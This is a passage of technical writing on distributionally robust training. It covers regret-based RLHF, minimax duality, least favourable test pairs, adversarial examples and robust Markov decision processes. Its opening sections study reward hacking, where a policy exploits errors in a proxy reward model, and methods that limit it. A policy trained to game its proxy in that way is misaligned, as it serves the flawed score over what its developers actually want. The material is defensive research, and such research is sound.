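The opponent does best by adding the whole budget δ to the score of one answer i. A rival policy that always gives answer i gains δ, while π gains only δ·πᵢ. The regret against that rival is therefore r̂ᵢ + δ − δ·πᵢ minus π's average proxy score, and the opponent picks the answer that makes this largest. For a given π, the regret is larger for answers with a higher proxy score and a lower probability under π.

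Suppose three answers have proxy scores 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. Always giving the first answer has a worst-case regret of 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, because the opponent promotes the second. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret gives the first answer with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. Its regret is 2 + 1.5 − 2.75 = 0.75, whichever of the two the opponent promotes. Standard DRO on the same set maximises the average proxy score minus δ times the largest probability of any answer. It gives the first two answers with equal probability, for an average proxy score of 2.5 instead of 2.75.

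Wang and colleagues prove that, if the proxy ranks all answers correctly, the regret policy has at least as high a true reward as the standard DRO policy. This assumption is strong here, since reward hacking occurs where the proxy ranks answers wrongly. Unlike the worst-case reward, regret also avoids the common-zero problem, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt raises the scores of the policy and its best rival equally.

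During training, the method adds a bonus to the proxy scores of threatening answers. The developer can't list all possible answers, so the algorithm samples a group of answers for each prompt. A "hard" version gives the whole bonus to the most threatening answer in the group, and a "soft" version spreads it over several. The rest of the algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that scores each answer relative to the others in its group.

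### Why the budget grows

The proxy's error should grow as the policy moves away from the starting policy π₀. Let h be the absolute error of the proxy on an answer. A standard inequality states that, for every λ > 0,

average of h under π ≤ (1/λ) · [ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of e^(λh) under π₀) ].

The last term doesn't change during training because π₀ is fixed. The KL divergence is the only part of the bound that grows, and the developer can estimate it from sampled answers. Wang and colleagues therefore set the budget to a base value plus α times the KL divergence.

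For example, suppose the proxy is wrong by 5 points on one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers and right on the rest. Its average error is 0.005 at the start. If training moves all the probability to the faulty answers while keeping their relative frequencies, the KL divergence is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and the average error is 5. With λ = 2, the inequality gives a bound of 5.02. A fixed budget that suited the start of training would be far too small by the end. But α depends on how large the rare errors are, which the developer usually doesn't know.

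### The experiment and its relevance to a core

Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model against a 184-million-parameter proxy. They measured quality with a separate gold model, which scored the same answer higher as the proxy did in 85.7 per cent of pairs. The table shows each method's highest gold reward during training, as a gain over the starting policy, averaged over five random seeds. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the older standard algorithm for this kind of training.

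| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

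Standard DRO and both ensemble rules did worse than making no correction. The hard version finished below GRPO, so regret alone doesn't explain the best result, which depended on the soft bonus and the growing budget. Wang and colleagues describe standard DRO as using a fixed budget, so the budget rule may also explain part of its gap from the top row. With a better proxy, which agreed with the gold model on 95.2 per cent of pairs, the methods' results were much closer together.

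The gold model was not used in the policy updates, but it was used to label the 20,000 comparisons for fine-tuning the proxy, make an initial estimate of the budget and help choose the remaining settings. It was also used to find the peak, which a developer without such a model would have to find by asking people. The value chosen for α, 10, was the largest tried.

None of the methods took the worst case over a core with more than one member. The ensemble mean corresponds to a core with a single distribution, and the variance penalty doesn't correspond to a core. The result for standard DRO doesn't transfer directly either, because its set allows errors on individual answers that no reward model in the ensemble has. That set can therefore penalise an answer just for being likely. A core over reward models can't, because if every model scores answer A at least as high as answer B, so does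 every weighted average, and A still ranks at least as high as B in the worst case. This makes the core less pessimistic, but it doesn't protect the policy from an error that all the models share. The Wasserstein set can include such an error if δ is large enough.

A developer could combine regret with a core over models. For each rival answer, the developer would take the rival's score under each model and subtract the policy's average score under that model. These differences act as losses, so when ν is convex, their Choquet integral with ν̄ is the policy's worst-case regret against that rival. The largest of these values over all rivals is the policy's worst-case regret. In the three-answer example, suppose each model's weight ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Against A, the even mixture has differences of 2 and −2, so its regret is 0.75·2 − 0.25·2 = 1, and its regret against B is also 1. A policy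 that always gives the same answer, whether A, B or C, has a worst-case regret of 2.

With 16 sampled answers and five models, this takes 16 sorts of five numbers per prompt. If the sample misses the strongest rival answer, the result understates the regret. The shortcut also lets the opponent choose new weights for every prompt. If the same weights must apply to all prompts, each rival is a whole policy, and finding the strongest one requires training another model.

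## Where minimax duality holds and where it fails for trained models

Worst-case training lets an imaginary opponent see the model before choosing a distribution from the core. The lowest worst-case loss that any model can reach is the robust value,

V = min over θ of [ max over P in the core of E_P[ℓ(θ, s)] ].

If the opponent has to choose first, the developer can fit the model to a known distribution. The result is the dual value,

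D = max over P in the core of [ min over θ of E_P[ℓ(θ, s)] ].

D is never larger than V, because seeing the opponent's choice first can't hurt the developer. Minimax duality holds when the two are equal. Otherwise V − D is the duality gap.

### What duality provides

Suppose the developer can choose only between the standard assistant, with losses 0, 1 and 4, and the cautious assistant, whose loss is always 1.2. Under the contamination core with ε = 0.2, the cautious assistant has the lower worst-case expected loss, so V = 1.2. If the opponent moves first and picks (0.40, 0.24, 0.36), the expected loss is 1.68 for the standard assistant and 1.2 for the cautious one. The developer can't get below 1.2, so D = V.

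A distribution that attains the dual value is called least favourable. When duality holds, the developer can train on this one distribution with ordinary methods, and the robust model is among the best responses to it. Each P in the core also certifies a lower bound on the worst-case loss of every model, namely the smallest expected loss that any model has under P. Here the bound from (0.40, 0.24, 0.36) is 1.2, so neither assistant can guarantee a lower loss and the search can stop. The bound is valid even when duality fails, but then it is below V for every P.

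### Sion's theorem

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved that the two values are equal under these conditions:

- The set of models and the set of distributions are both convex, and at least one of them is compact.
- For every P, the expected loss is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in θ.
- For every θ, the expected loss is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in P.

A set of lists of n numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded. Closed means that the set contains the limit of every convergent sequence in it. A function of θ is quasi-convex if, for every c, the models with a loss of at most c form a convex set. Every convex function is quasi-convex. A function is quasi-concave if its negative is quasi-convex. Lower semicontinuity means that the loss of a limiting model is never above the limit of the losses. Upper semicontinuity means that the expected loss under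 a limiting distribution is never below the limit of the expected losses.

Sion gives an example in which only one of these conditions fails. The developer picks a number v between 0 and 1, and the opponent picks a number u in the same range. The loss is 0 if u is below 1/2 and v = 0, or if u is at least 1/2 and v = 1. Otherwise it is 1. A developer who moves second can always get 0, but if the developer moves first, the opponent can always make the loss 1. Duality fails because, when v = 1, the loss drops from 1 to 0 at u = 1/2, so it is not upper semicontinuous in u.

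The same paper contains a version due to Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan that is more useful for neural networks, because the set of models need not be convex. It requires the core to be compact and the expected loss to be upper semicontinuous in P. It also requires that, for any two models and any weighted average of their expected losses, there is a single model whose expected loss is at most that average under every P in the core. This last condition depends only on which losses the models can achieve, so the loss can have any shape as a function of the parameters.

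### The core's side of the conditions

A core is always convex because the average of two distributions that respect the minimum probabilities also respects them. Expected loss is linear in P and therefore quasi-concave. With finitely many outcomes, the core is also compact and expected loss is continuous in P. Any failure of duality must then come from the set of models.

With infinitely many outcomes, the core can also cause duality to fail. The core is compact among ordinary distributions only if the capacity satisfies a continuity condition. When closed events shrink towards a limit, their upper bounds must fall to the upper bound of that limit. Contamination violates this condition when outcomes can be arbitrarily extreme. For example, the event that a request has at least n tokens shrinks to the impossible event as n grows, but its upper bound never falls below ε.

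Suppose the assistant fails on requests longer than some limit and has no loss on the rest, and the developer can set the limit at any finite length. With ε = 0.1, the opponent can always place a tenth of the requests beyond the limit, so V = 0.1. If the opponent has to choose an ordinary distribution first, the developer can set a limit that almost no request exceeds, so D = 0. Randomising over limits doesn't close the gap between V and D. Including finitely additive probabilities in the core does, because one of them places a tenth of the probability beyond every finite length. But no data set can come from such a distribution, so the developer can't train on it. Capping the length of requests also closes the gap, since the list of possible requests is then finite.

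Unbounded losses break the upper semicontinuity of expected loss. If the opponent moves probability 1/n to a case with loss n, the change in the distribution vanishes as n grows, but the expected loss rises by about 1. Restricting contamination to a bulk set avoids this. Even with bounded losses, Chen and colleagues note that no worst distribution exists if no case attains the supremum of the loss. The developer then has to use a distribution that is nearly the worst.

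### Least favourable pairs in hypothesis testing

The strongest duality result for capacities is in hypothesis testing. A test is a rule for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample, for example whether ordinary or hostile users wrote a batch of requests. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that when both distributions are known exactly, the best test compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. This ratio is the probability of the sample under one distribution divided by its probability under the other.

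Huber and Strassen's *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities* (1973) replaces each of the two distributions being tested with a set of distributions described by a 2-alternating capacity. Each set is the core of a convex capacity. The paper proves that the minimax test is still an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between two fixed distributions, one from each set, called the least favourable pair.

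Suppose a filter gives each request a low, medium or high score, and the developer allows 10 per cent contamination in both groups.

| Score | Ordinary users | Hostile users | Ratio | Ordinary, least favourable | Hostile, least favourable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.118 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 1 |
| High | 0.02 | 0.80 | 40 | 0.118 | 0.720 | 6.1 |

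The opponent uses the contamination to make each group look like the other, so each high score in a batch now multiplies the evidence for hostile users by 6.1 instead of 40. Huber introduced this clipping in 1965, and *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) explains that it stops a few contaminated observations from dominating the evidence.

If a capacity is convex, one member of its core can attain the bounds on all the events "the likelihood ratio is at least t", because these events are nested. But the ratio depends on which pair of distributions is chosen, one from each core. Huber and Strassen proved that some pair is the worst case for the ordering of outcomes given by its own likelihood ratio.

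Here the same pair of least favourable distributions works for every threshold, whereas in ordinary duality a least favourable distribution usually depends on the loss. *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* (2018) explains that the pair minimises every f-divergence between the two sets, so the developer can compute it before choosing a decision rule. Computing the pair in advance no longer works for tests that can stop early, because the worst distributions then depend on the data so far. The same paper found no capacity-based solution for choosing among more than two hypotheses.

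Contamination and total variation neighbourhoods both have least favourable pairs. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also verifies the condition for the likelihood-ratio bound. Bednarski (1982) proved a partial converse, that if least informative pairs exist, a 2-alternating capacity generates the set. Neighbourhoods based on the Hellinger distance, another f-divergence, have no such pairs, according to *Neighborhoods as Nuisance Parameters?* (2014). But *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) points out that Huber and Strassen's condition isn't necessary for a useful test to exist. A developer can also certify a candidate test directly by finding a pair of distributions under which no test does better than the candidate's worst case.

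### Small changes to the input

A similar result holds for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier fail. Suppose an opponent can move each input by a distance of at most r. The largest probability that the opponent can give an event A is

ν̄(A) = probability that the original input lies within r of A.

For each set A, consider the probability that a random input lies within distance r of A. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that this function of A is a 2-alternating capacity when inputs are lists of numbers. Intuitively, this follows from Choquet's random sets, because a ball of radius r around a random input is a random set that intersects A with exactly this probability. The core contains the distributions that the opponent can produce by moving each input by at most r.

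Pydi and Jog consider two classes, a loss of 1 for each error, and classifiers that can assign the positive label to any measurable region of the input space. They prove that duality holds and that both sides attain their optimum, so an optimal robust deterministic classifier and a least favourable pair of distributions exist. If the classes are equally common, the lowest worst-case error is (1 − d)/2, where d is the smallest total variation distance between a distribution in one class's core and a distribution in the other's.

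The developer doesn't need to randomise here. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier gives input x the positive label. The classifier's worst-case error is the sum of two Choquet integrals, one for each class. This sum equals the average, over thresholds t between 0 and 1, of the worst-case errors of the deterministic classifiers that give the positive label where h(x) > t. At least one of these deterministic classifiers therefore has a worst-case error no higher than the randomised classifier's.

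*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which randomising helps because the developer has only two classifiers. All negative cases are at 0, positive cases are split equally between −1 and 1, the classes are equally common, and r = 1. One classifier labels cases positive only below −0.5, and the other only above 0.5.

| Classifiers available | Lowest worst-case error |
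|---|---|
| Either of the two | 1 |
| Random choice between the two | 0.75 |
| Any region | 0.5 |

The even mixture has h = 0.5 on both outer regions and h = 0 in the middle. A threshold below 0.5 produces a classifier that labels both outer regions positive and has a worst-case error of 1. A higher threshold produces one that labels everything negative and has a worst-case error of 0.5. These two errors average 0.75, the same as the mixture's worst-case error. The always-negative classifier is the best possible, but it wasn't one of the two options.

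A trained network can represent only some decision regions, so the result for unrestricted classifiers doesn't guarantee that a single network is optimal. Pydi and Jog also say it is unclear how to extend their equilibrium result beyond two classes and the error rate. Meunier and colleagues' theorem covers more cases. It holds for bounded losses that are upper semicontinuous in the input and, under mild technical conditions, for any parametric family of classifiers. However, the developer must be able to randomise over the family.

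*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that no deterministic classifier is in equilibrium with its attacker. Pydi and Jog explain that this paper studies a different game, in which the attacker is penalized for changing inputs instead of being held to a fixed limit on the changes.

### Two models and a duality gap

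A network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so Sion's theorem doesn't apply to training a single network. Duality can fail with as few as two states and two models. For example, it fails when the first model has losses (0, 1), the second has losses (1, 0), and the core gives the first state a probability p between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Choice | Expected loss at p | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
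| First model | 1 − p | 0.7, at p = 0.3 |
| Second model | p | 0.7, at p = 0.7 |
| Even random mixture | 0.5 | 0.5, at every p |

If the opponent moves first, its best choice is p = 0.5, because at any other value one of the models has an expected loss below 0.5. The dual value is therefore 0.5. The robust value for a single model is 0.7, so the duality gap is 0.2. Kneser and Fan's condition fails because no available model has a loss of at most 0.5 in both states. Mixing the models adds an option that meets this bound, which closes the gap.

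Averaging the models' outputs can do better than choosing between them at random. Suppose each model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in its good state and 0.1 in its bad state. Its cross-entropy losses are then about 0.11 and 2.30, respectively.

| Choice | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Either model alone | 1.64 |
| Even random mixture | 1.20 |
| Average of the two predictions | 0.69 |

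The averaged prediction gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 in both states. It does better than the random mixture because cross-entropy is convex in the prediction, so the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. Averaging requires two model runs per request, but a single network of twice the width could contain both networks side by side and average their output scores. Cross-entropy is also convex in those scores, so very wide networks can come close to meeting Kneser and Fan's condition even though their loss isn't convex in the parameters. But training may not find the averaged network, and the argument doesn't apply to the error rate, which isn't convex in the output.

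### When randomising is legitimate

*“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) studies when a random decision beats every fixed one. In one example, a manager picks one of five projects whose chances of success are uncertain. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of $0.50 million. Choosing at random among three projects, with probabilities of 47, 30 and 23 per cent, raises this to $1.48 million.

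Randomising provably can't help if the set of options and the risk measure are both convex. But for every ambiguity-averse risk measure that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a problem with a non-convex set of options in which a random choice is strictly better. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) reports significant gains from randomising in an applied problem, choosing which parts of an opponent's network to block.

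Delage and colleagues also prove that randomising never helps under a spectral risk measure when the distribution is known. This is surprising, because a spectral risk measure is itself a worst case over a core. Randomising doesn't help because this worst case is also taken over the probabilities of the coin flip used to randomise.

In the two-model example, suppose the reference distribution gives each state a probability of 0.5 and the opponent can make any outcome at most 1.4 times as likely. If the outcomes are the two states, p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and the even mixture has a worst case of 0.5. If the outcomes are pairs of a state and a coin result, each of the four pairs has a reference probability of 0.25, which the opponent can raise to 0.35. Two of the pairs have a loss of 1, so the mixture's worst case is 0.7, the same as for either model alone.

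The developer therefore has to decide whether the opponent can influence the random draw and whether bad draws matter apart from their effect on the average. A core over requests alone is appropriate if the server makes a fresh, hidden draw for each request and the developer cares about the average loss. A core over requests and draws is better if a single failure does serious harm or if hostile users can repeat a request until they get a favourable draw.

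The timing of the draw matters too. If the developer tosses the coin once and deploys the same model to everyone, all users get a model with a worst case of 0.7. The 0.5 is then an average over two possible deployments, only one of which happens. Economists disagree about how to value such a mixture. *Randomize at your own Risk* recounts Howard Raiffa's 1961 argument that randomising can turn uncertainty into known risk, which makes aversion to uncertainty harder to defend. Delage and colleagues report a general consensus that a decision maker shouldn't benefit from a draw that comes before the decision. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, go further and axiomatise a person who avoids such early draws because the draws add uncertain events without hedging.

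A developer may also want to ignore the result of the draw. In another of Delage and colleagues' examples, the best lottery selects between two projects that are each riskier than a third. Once the manager knows the result, they would rather switch to the third project. Delage and colleagues suggest committing in advance, for instance by having an outside party make the draw or by announcing the strategy publicly. A server that makes the draw automatically for every request has the same effect, provided nobody overrides it.

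### When the distribution reacts to the model

Minimax duality assumes that the core stays the same whichever model the developer deploys. But users may change their requests in response to the model, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction.

If the distribution shifts in response to a deployed model but stays inside the core, the upper bound still holds, because the worst case already covers that distribution. For example, if deploying either of the two models raises the share of its bad state to at most 0.7, the loss stays within the guaranteed bound of 0.7. If hostile users raise the share to 0.9, the loss is 0.9, which exceeds the bound.

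The lower bound can fail if users avoid the requests that a model handles badly. If each model's bad state then has a share of only 0.3, both models have an actual loss of 0.3, which is below the dual value of 0.5. The dual value is still a lower bound on the worst-case loss over the fixed core, but not on a deployed model's actual loss.

Retraining on recent traffic can also cycle between two models. If the first model attracts requests from the second state, the developer's best response is to deploy the second model. That model then attracts requests from the first state, so the best response is to switch back.

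A developer can let the size of the core depend on the model, as with the error budget that grows as a policy moves away from its starting point. For contamination with share ε(θ), the gradient of the worst-case loss then has an extra term, the gradient of ε(θ) times the difference between the largest loss and the mean loss. The training loop with sorted weights omits this term, so it ignores the benefit of choosing a model with a smaller ε(θ). The usual dual value is also undefined, because it requires the opponent to choose first from a single set of distributions, and that set now depends on the model.

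### When training fails to find the solution

Training can fail even when the duality gap is zero. Let the developer choose the probability w of using the first model, while the opponent chooses p. The expected loss of the mixture is

w·(1 − p) + (1 − w)·p = 0.5 − 2·(w − 0.5)·(p − 0.5).

This is linear in each variable, so duality holds, with the solution at w = p = 0.5. If both sides take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the developer downhill and the opponent uphill, each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + 4η², so the two choices spiral outwards. With η = 0.1 and a start at w = 0.55 and p = 0.5, the distance grows from 0.05 to 0.2 in about 70 steps. By then the opponent is close to the edge of the core.

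Computing the worst distribution exactly at each step avoids the spiral, because the developer is reducing a single function, the worst-case loss. The penalty on the opponent's weights in Prospect and DRAGO also damps the spiral if the losses are convex. Another remedy is to average the choices over many steps. This works for w, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture. For a network, averaging the parameters of saved versions gives a different network, so the developer has to keep the versions and either randomise between them or average their outputs.

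Training can also stop at a local solution. Suppose we add a third model with a loss of 0.4 in both states and parameters far from those of the other two. The robust value and the dual value are now both 0.4, so there is no duality gap. A training run that starts near the first model may still end there, with a worst case of 0.7. The developer sees the same worst case as in the two-model example, but more training runs could now reduce it to 0.4.

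A third problem is that the opponent may not find the true maximum. Sorting gives the exact worst case if the capacity is convex and the losses of all outcomes are known. Sorting within minibatches is inexact, and Mehta and colleagues note that the resulting bias doesn't disappear as training continues. The worst case is harder to compute under contamination by unseen requests, because the developer has to search for the request with the largest loss. If a search on the standard assistant finds a loss of 2.5 instead of 4, the computed worst case is 0.8·1.1 + 0.2·2.5 = 1.38 instead of 1.68. Missing the largest loss by an amount Δ lowers the result by ε·Δ, and it is then no longer an upper bound.

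### Why a good response to the worst distribution may not be robust

Finding a least favourable distribution and then training on it in the ordinary way can fail to produce the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss, as the two assistants show. Under (0.52, 0.24, 0.24), which belongs to the core, the standard version's expected loss is 0.24·1 + 0.24·4 = 1.2, the same as the cautious version's. This distribution is least favourable because neither version does better than 1.2 under it. Both versions are therefore best responses to it, so ordinary training could select the standard version, even though its worst-case expected loss is 1.68.

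In the two-model example, both models are best responses to p = 0.5, but neither is as robust as the mixture. Such ties are typical because the opponent often does best by making the developer indifferent between several models.

A best response is robust if duality holds, a robust model exists and the best response is unique. Strong convexity guarantees uniqueness, but small training errors can still be costly. Suppose the expected loss under the least favourable distribution rises by at least (μ/2) times the squared distance from its minimum, and the loss in any state changes by at most G per unit of distance. A model whose expected loss is within δ of the minimum can then have a worst-case loss up to

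G·√(2δ/μ)

above V. With G = 1, μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this is about 0.14, or 140 times the training error. It is an upper limit, so the actual increase may be much smaller. The developer should therefore always compute the worst case of the final model over the whole core, not only its loss under the distribution used for training.

### Measuring the gap

A developer can compute upper and lower bounds on the robust value to find out how far a trained model might be from the best possible one.

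1. Compute the upper bound U, the worst-case loss of the final model over the whole core. If ν is convex, this takes one sort.
2. Choose a distribution P in the core by averaging the worst-case weights from the later part of training.
3. Find a lower bound L on the expected loss of every possible model under P.
4. Compute M, the worst-case loss of the best random mixture of saved models. For a finite list of models and outcomes, this is a linear programme.
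5. Report U, M, L and the total gap U − L.

The averaging in step 2 matters because the worst-case weights at any one moment are usually at a corner of the core. In the two-model example, the corners p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 each give a lower bound of only 0.3, while their average, p = 0.5, gives 0.5.

Step 3 is the hardest for a neural network. Training a new network on P doesn't give a lower bound, because a better network may exist. If the new network reaches a loss of 0.45, the developer knows only that the minimum is at most 0.45. The bound has to come from an argument that covers every model in the class:

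- **Convex problems.** If the developer freezes all but the last layer, training that layer with cross-entropy is a convex problem. A solver can compute a valid lower bound for every last layer on the same features. It says nothing about networks with different features.
- **Conflicting labels.** If 30 per cent of competent annotators would give a certain input one label and 70 per cent the other, no classifier can have an expected error below 30 per cent on that input.
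- **Matched inputs.** Suppose an opponent can move inputs by up to r, and the test set has 1,000 examples of each class. If the developer finds 100 separate pairs of opposite examples that are at most 2r apart, the opponent can move both members of each pair to their midpoint. Any classifier then gets at least one of the two wrong, so the worst-case error is at least 100/2,000, or 5 per cent. This is the finite-sample form of Pydi and Jog's formula.

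For a network that can fit all its training data, the average training loss gives a lower bound of only zero.

In the two-model example, every part of the gap can be calculated. Suppose training stopped slightly early, at a model with losses (0.1, 1), and the developer used p = 0.45 for the lower bound.

| Quantity | Value | Excess over the next row | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case of the trained model (U) | 0.73 | 0.03 | Optimisation error |
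| Worst case of the best single model (V) | 0.70 | 0.20 | Duality gap |
| Worst case of the best mixture, equal to D | 0.50 | 0.05 | P isn't least favourable |
| Lower bound (L) | 0.45 | | |

For a real network, the developer knows U, M and L but not the two middle values. If new training runs lower U, the reduction was optimisation error. If a mixture of saved models has a worst case M below U, the developer can get that improvement by randomising or, for a convex loss, by averaging outputs. However, U − M isn't necessarily the duality gap, since a better single model might achieve the same result. The remaining gap, M − L, could exist because training hasn't found better models or because the lower bound is weak, and only more training or a better bound can distinguish these causes.

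When the losses are convex and Sion's other conditions hold, the duality gap is zero. All of U − L then comes from an imperfect model, an imperfect P or a loose bound on the minimum under P, and the developer can keep training until U − L is small enough.

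## Tasks with many steps

The discussion so far covers a model that acts only once. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program acts, observes the result and acts again, and each observation changes which distributions remain plausible. The plan with the best worst case at the start can therefore have a worse worst case than another plan after an observation, whatever the agent observes.

### A preference that reverses

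Ellsberg's urn illustrates the problem. A third of its balls are red, and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. A worst-case agent prefers a bet on "green or blue", which wins with probability 2/3, to a bet on "red or blue", whose probability of winning could be as low as 1/3 if there are no blue balls.

Now someone draws a ball and announces only whether it is blue. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the first bet wins on green and the second on red. Let g be the share of green balls, which is between 0 and 2/3. Bayes' rule, applied to each distribution in the core separately, gives

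P(red | not blue) = (1/3) / (1/3 + g),

which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The probability of green therefore ranges from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Worst case at the start | Worst case if the ball isn't blue |
|---|---|---|
| Green or blue | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or blue | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent now prefers "red or blue" if the ball isn't blue and is indifferent if it is. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. An agent that can swap bets after the announcement will do so whenever the swap matters, so in effect it holds "red or blue" from the start, and its worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 instead of 2/3. If it foresees this, it will give up some of its payoff to avoid hearing the announcement.

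This happens because updating removes an offsetting effect. In an urn without green balls, two thirds of the balls are blue, so the bet on "green or blue" is likely to win before the announcement. Once blue is ruled out, the blue balls no longer make up for the missing green ones, and the bet is sure to lose in that urn.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, give the condition that rules out such reversals. Suppose the agent will learn which of the events E₁, …, Eₙ has occurred. The set of distributions is rectangular if it contains every distribution of the form

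Q(A) = P₀(E₁)·P₁(A | E₁) + … + P₀(Eₙ)·Pₙ(A | Eₙ),

where P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ are any members of the set. The opponent can thus take the probabilities of the news from one member and the probabilities after each piece of news from others. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that uses the worst-case rule at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each member by Bayes' rule. It can then plan backwards, computing the worst case of the last step first and using the result as the payoff of the step before.

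The core of a convex capacity usually isn't rectangular, because a capacity bounds the probabilities of events, while a rectangular set needs separate bounds on conditional probabilities. For example, "red has probability at least 1/3 if the ball isn't blue" means that P(red) is at least half of P(green), and no minimum probability for an event can express that. With three possible colours, a core is rectangular for an announcement of whether the ball is blue only if the share of blue is known exactly or nothing is known about how the rest divide between red and green.

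Rectangularity also depends on what the agent learns and when. The urn's core is already rectangular if the announcement reveals whether the ball is red. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) warns that calling a set rectangular can be misleading without specifying the order of learning. This matters for an agent that can decide which file to open first, because that choice affects the order in which it learns.

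### What is lost by enlarging the core

The obvious repair is to add all the missing combinations, which gives the smallest rectangular set that contains the core. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, compute this set for the urn, with blue and green swapped. In the colours used here, the enlarged set contains both (1/9, 2/9, 6/9) and (1, 0, 0) for red, green and blue, so it no longer fixes the share of red balls, which was the one firm fact about the urn.

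| Bet | Worst case over the core | Worst case over the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Green or blue | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or blue | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent is now consistent because its first choice has changed to "red or blue". It even prefers a bet on red to a bet on "green or blue", although it was told that twice as many balls win the second bet. Bastianello and colleagues accept this as the effect of news that makes the situation more ambiguous. They also quote an objection by Paolo Ghirardato and his co-authors, who think dynamic consistency is compelling only for choices that ambiguity doesn't affect. Epstein and Schneider concede that consistency is problematic in the urn example, but find it natural where people already think in terms of what may happen next.

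The enlarged set is no longer a core. The smallest core containing it also includes (1/9, 6/9, 2/9), under which red has a probability of 1/7 once blue is excluded. Making that core rectangular lowers the minimum probability of red to 1/21. Repeating the two steps drives this minimum towards 0, and in the limit the only remaining bound is that blue has a probability of at most 2/3.

In long tasks, the enlargement can remove nearly all the information. Suppose a developer allows 5 per cent contamination of the distribution over whole sequences of observations, and each observation is a fair coin toss under the reference distribution. The opponent can put all of the contamination on whichever history the agent has just seen. If that history has reference probability p, the contamination can make up a share 0.05/(0.95·p + 0.05) of the distribution over what follows.

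| Observations so far | Reference probability of the history | Largest foreign share of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 10% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 63% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 98% |

The enlarged set allows this after every history at once. By the tenth observation, the agent is planning for an almost completely unknown world.

It is better to start by choosing a set of distributions for each step. Epstein and Schneider show that any choice of sets for the next observation generates exactly one rectangular set for the whole sequence. Each one-step set can be the core of a convex capacity, so the agent can compute a Choquet integral at every step. But the deviations allowed at each step accumulate. With 5 per cent contamination at each of 20 steps, the probability that at least one step comes from the contaminating distribution can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

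### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces these transition probabilities with a set and looks for the policy with the best worst case. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains how rectangularity makes such problems tractable. In the simplest version, the opponent chooses the transition probabilities separately for each pair of state s and action a. If each of these sets is the core of a convex capacity ν with subscripts s and a, the value V of a state satisfies

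V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ·∫V dν_{s,a} ],

where r is the reward and γ < 1 is the discount on later rewards. The developer starts with any guess for V and applies the formula until the values stop changing. Each round takes one sort of the states by value, which serves all state–action pairs. For contamination, the integral is (1 − ε) times the mean next value plus ε times the lowest.

Rectangularity can be far too pessimistic when the unknown is a fixed fact. A construction from Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, makes this easy to see. An agent takes three steps and chooses between two actions at each. Under one transition model, the first action costs 1, 2 and 3 at the successive steps and the second costs nothing. Under the other model, the costs are reversed. For agents that don't randomise, the lowest worst-case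 totals are:

| What the opponent can do | What the agent can use | Worst-case total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model afresh at every step | Anything | 6 |
| Choose one model for the whole task | Only the current step | 3 |
| Choose one model for the whole task | Its memory of earlier steps | 1 |

An agent with memory learns at the first step which model is right and avoids all later losses. Under the rectangular set this knowledge is useless, because the opponent can change the model at the next step. The rectangular set therefore suits the case of a hostile user who changes tactics during a conversation, but not that of an agent with two conflicting reward models, one of which is right throughout.

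Fixing the model makes planning harder, however. Without memory or randomisation, the agent in this example has to split the costs into two groups that are as equal as possible, and deciding whether an equal split exists is NP-complete. Li proves that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard even with two transition models and an agent that may randomise. He also constructs a case in which gradient training can stop at a policy with a worst-case cost of 0, although another policy reaches −1. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that the planning problem is also NP-hard when the transition sets are rectangular but the uncertain costs are linked across states, as when a single unknown reward model applies everywhere.

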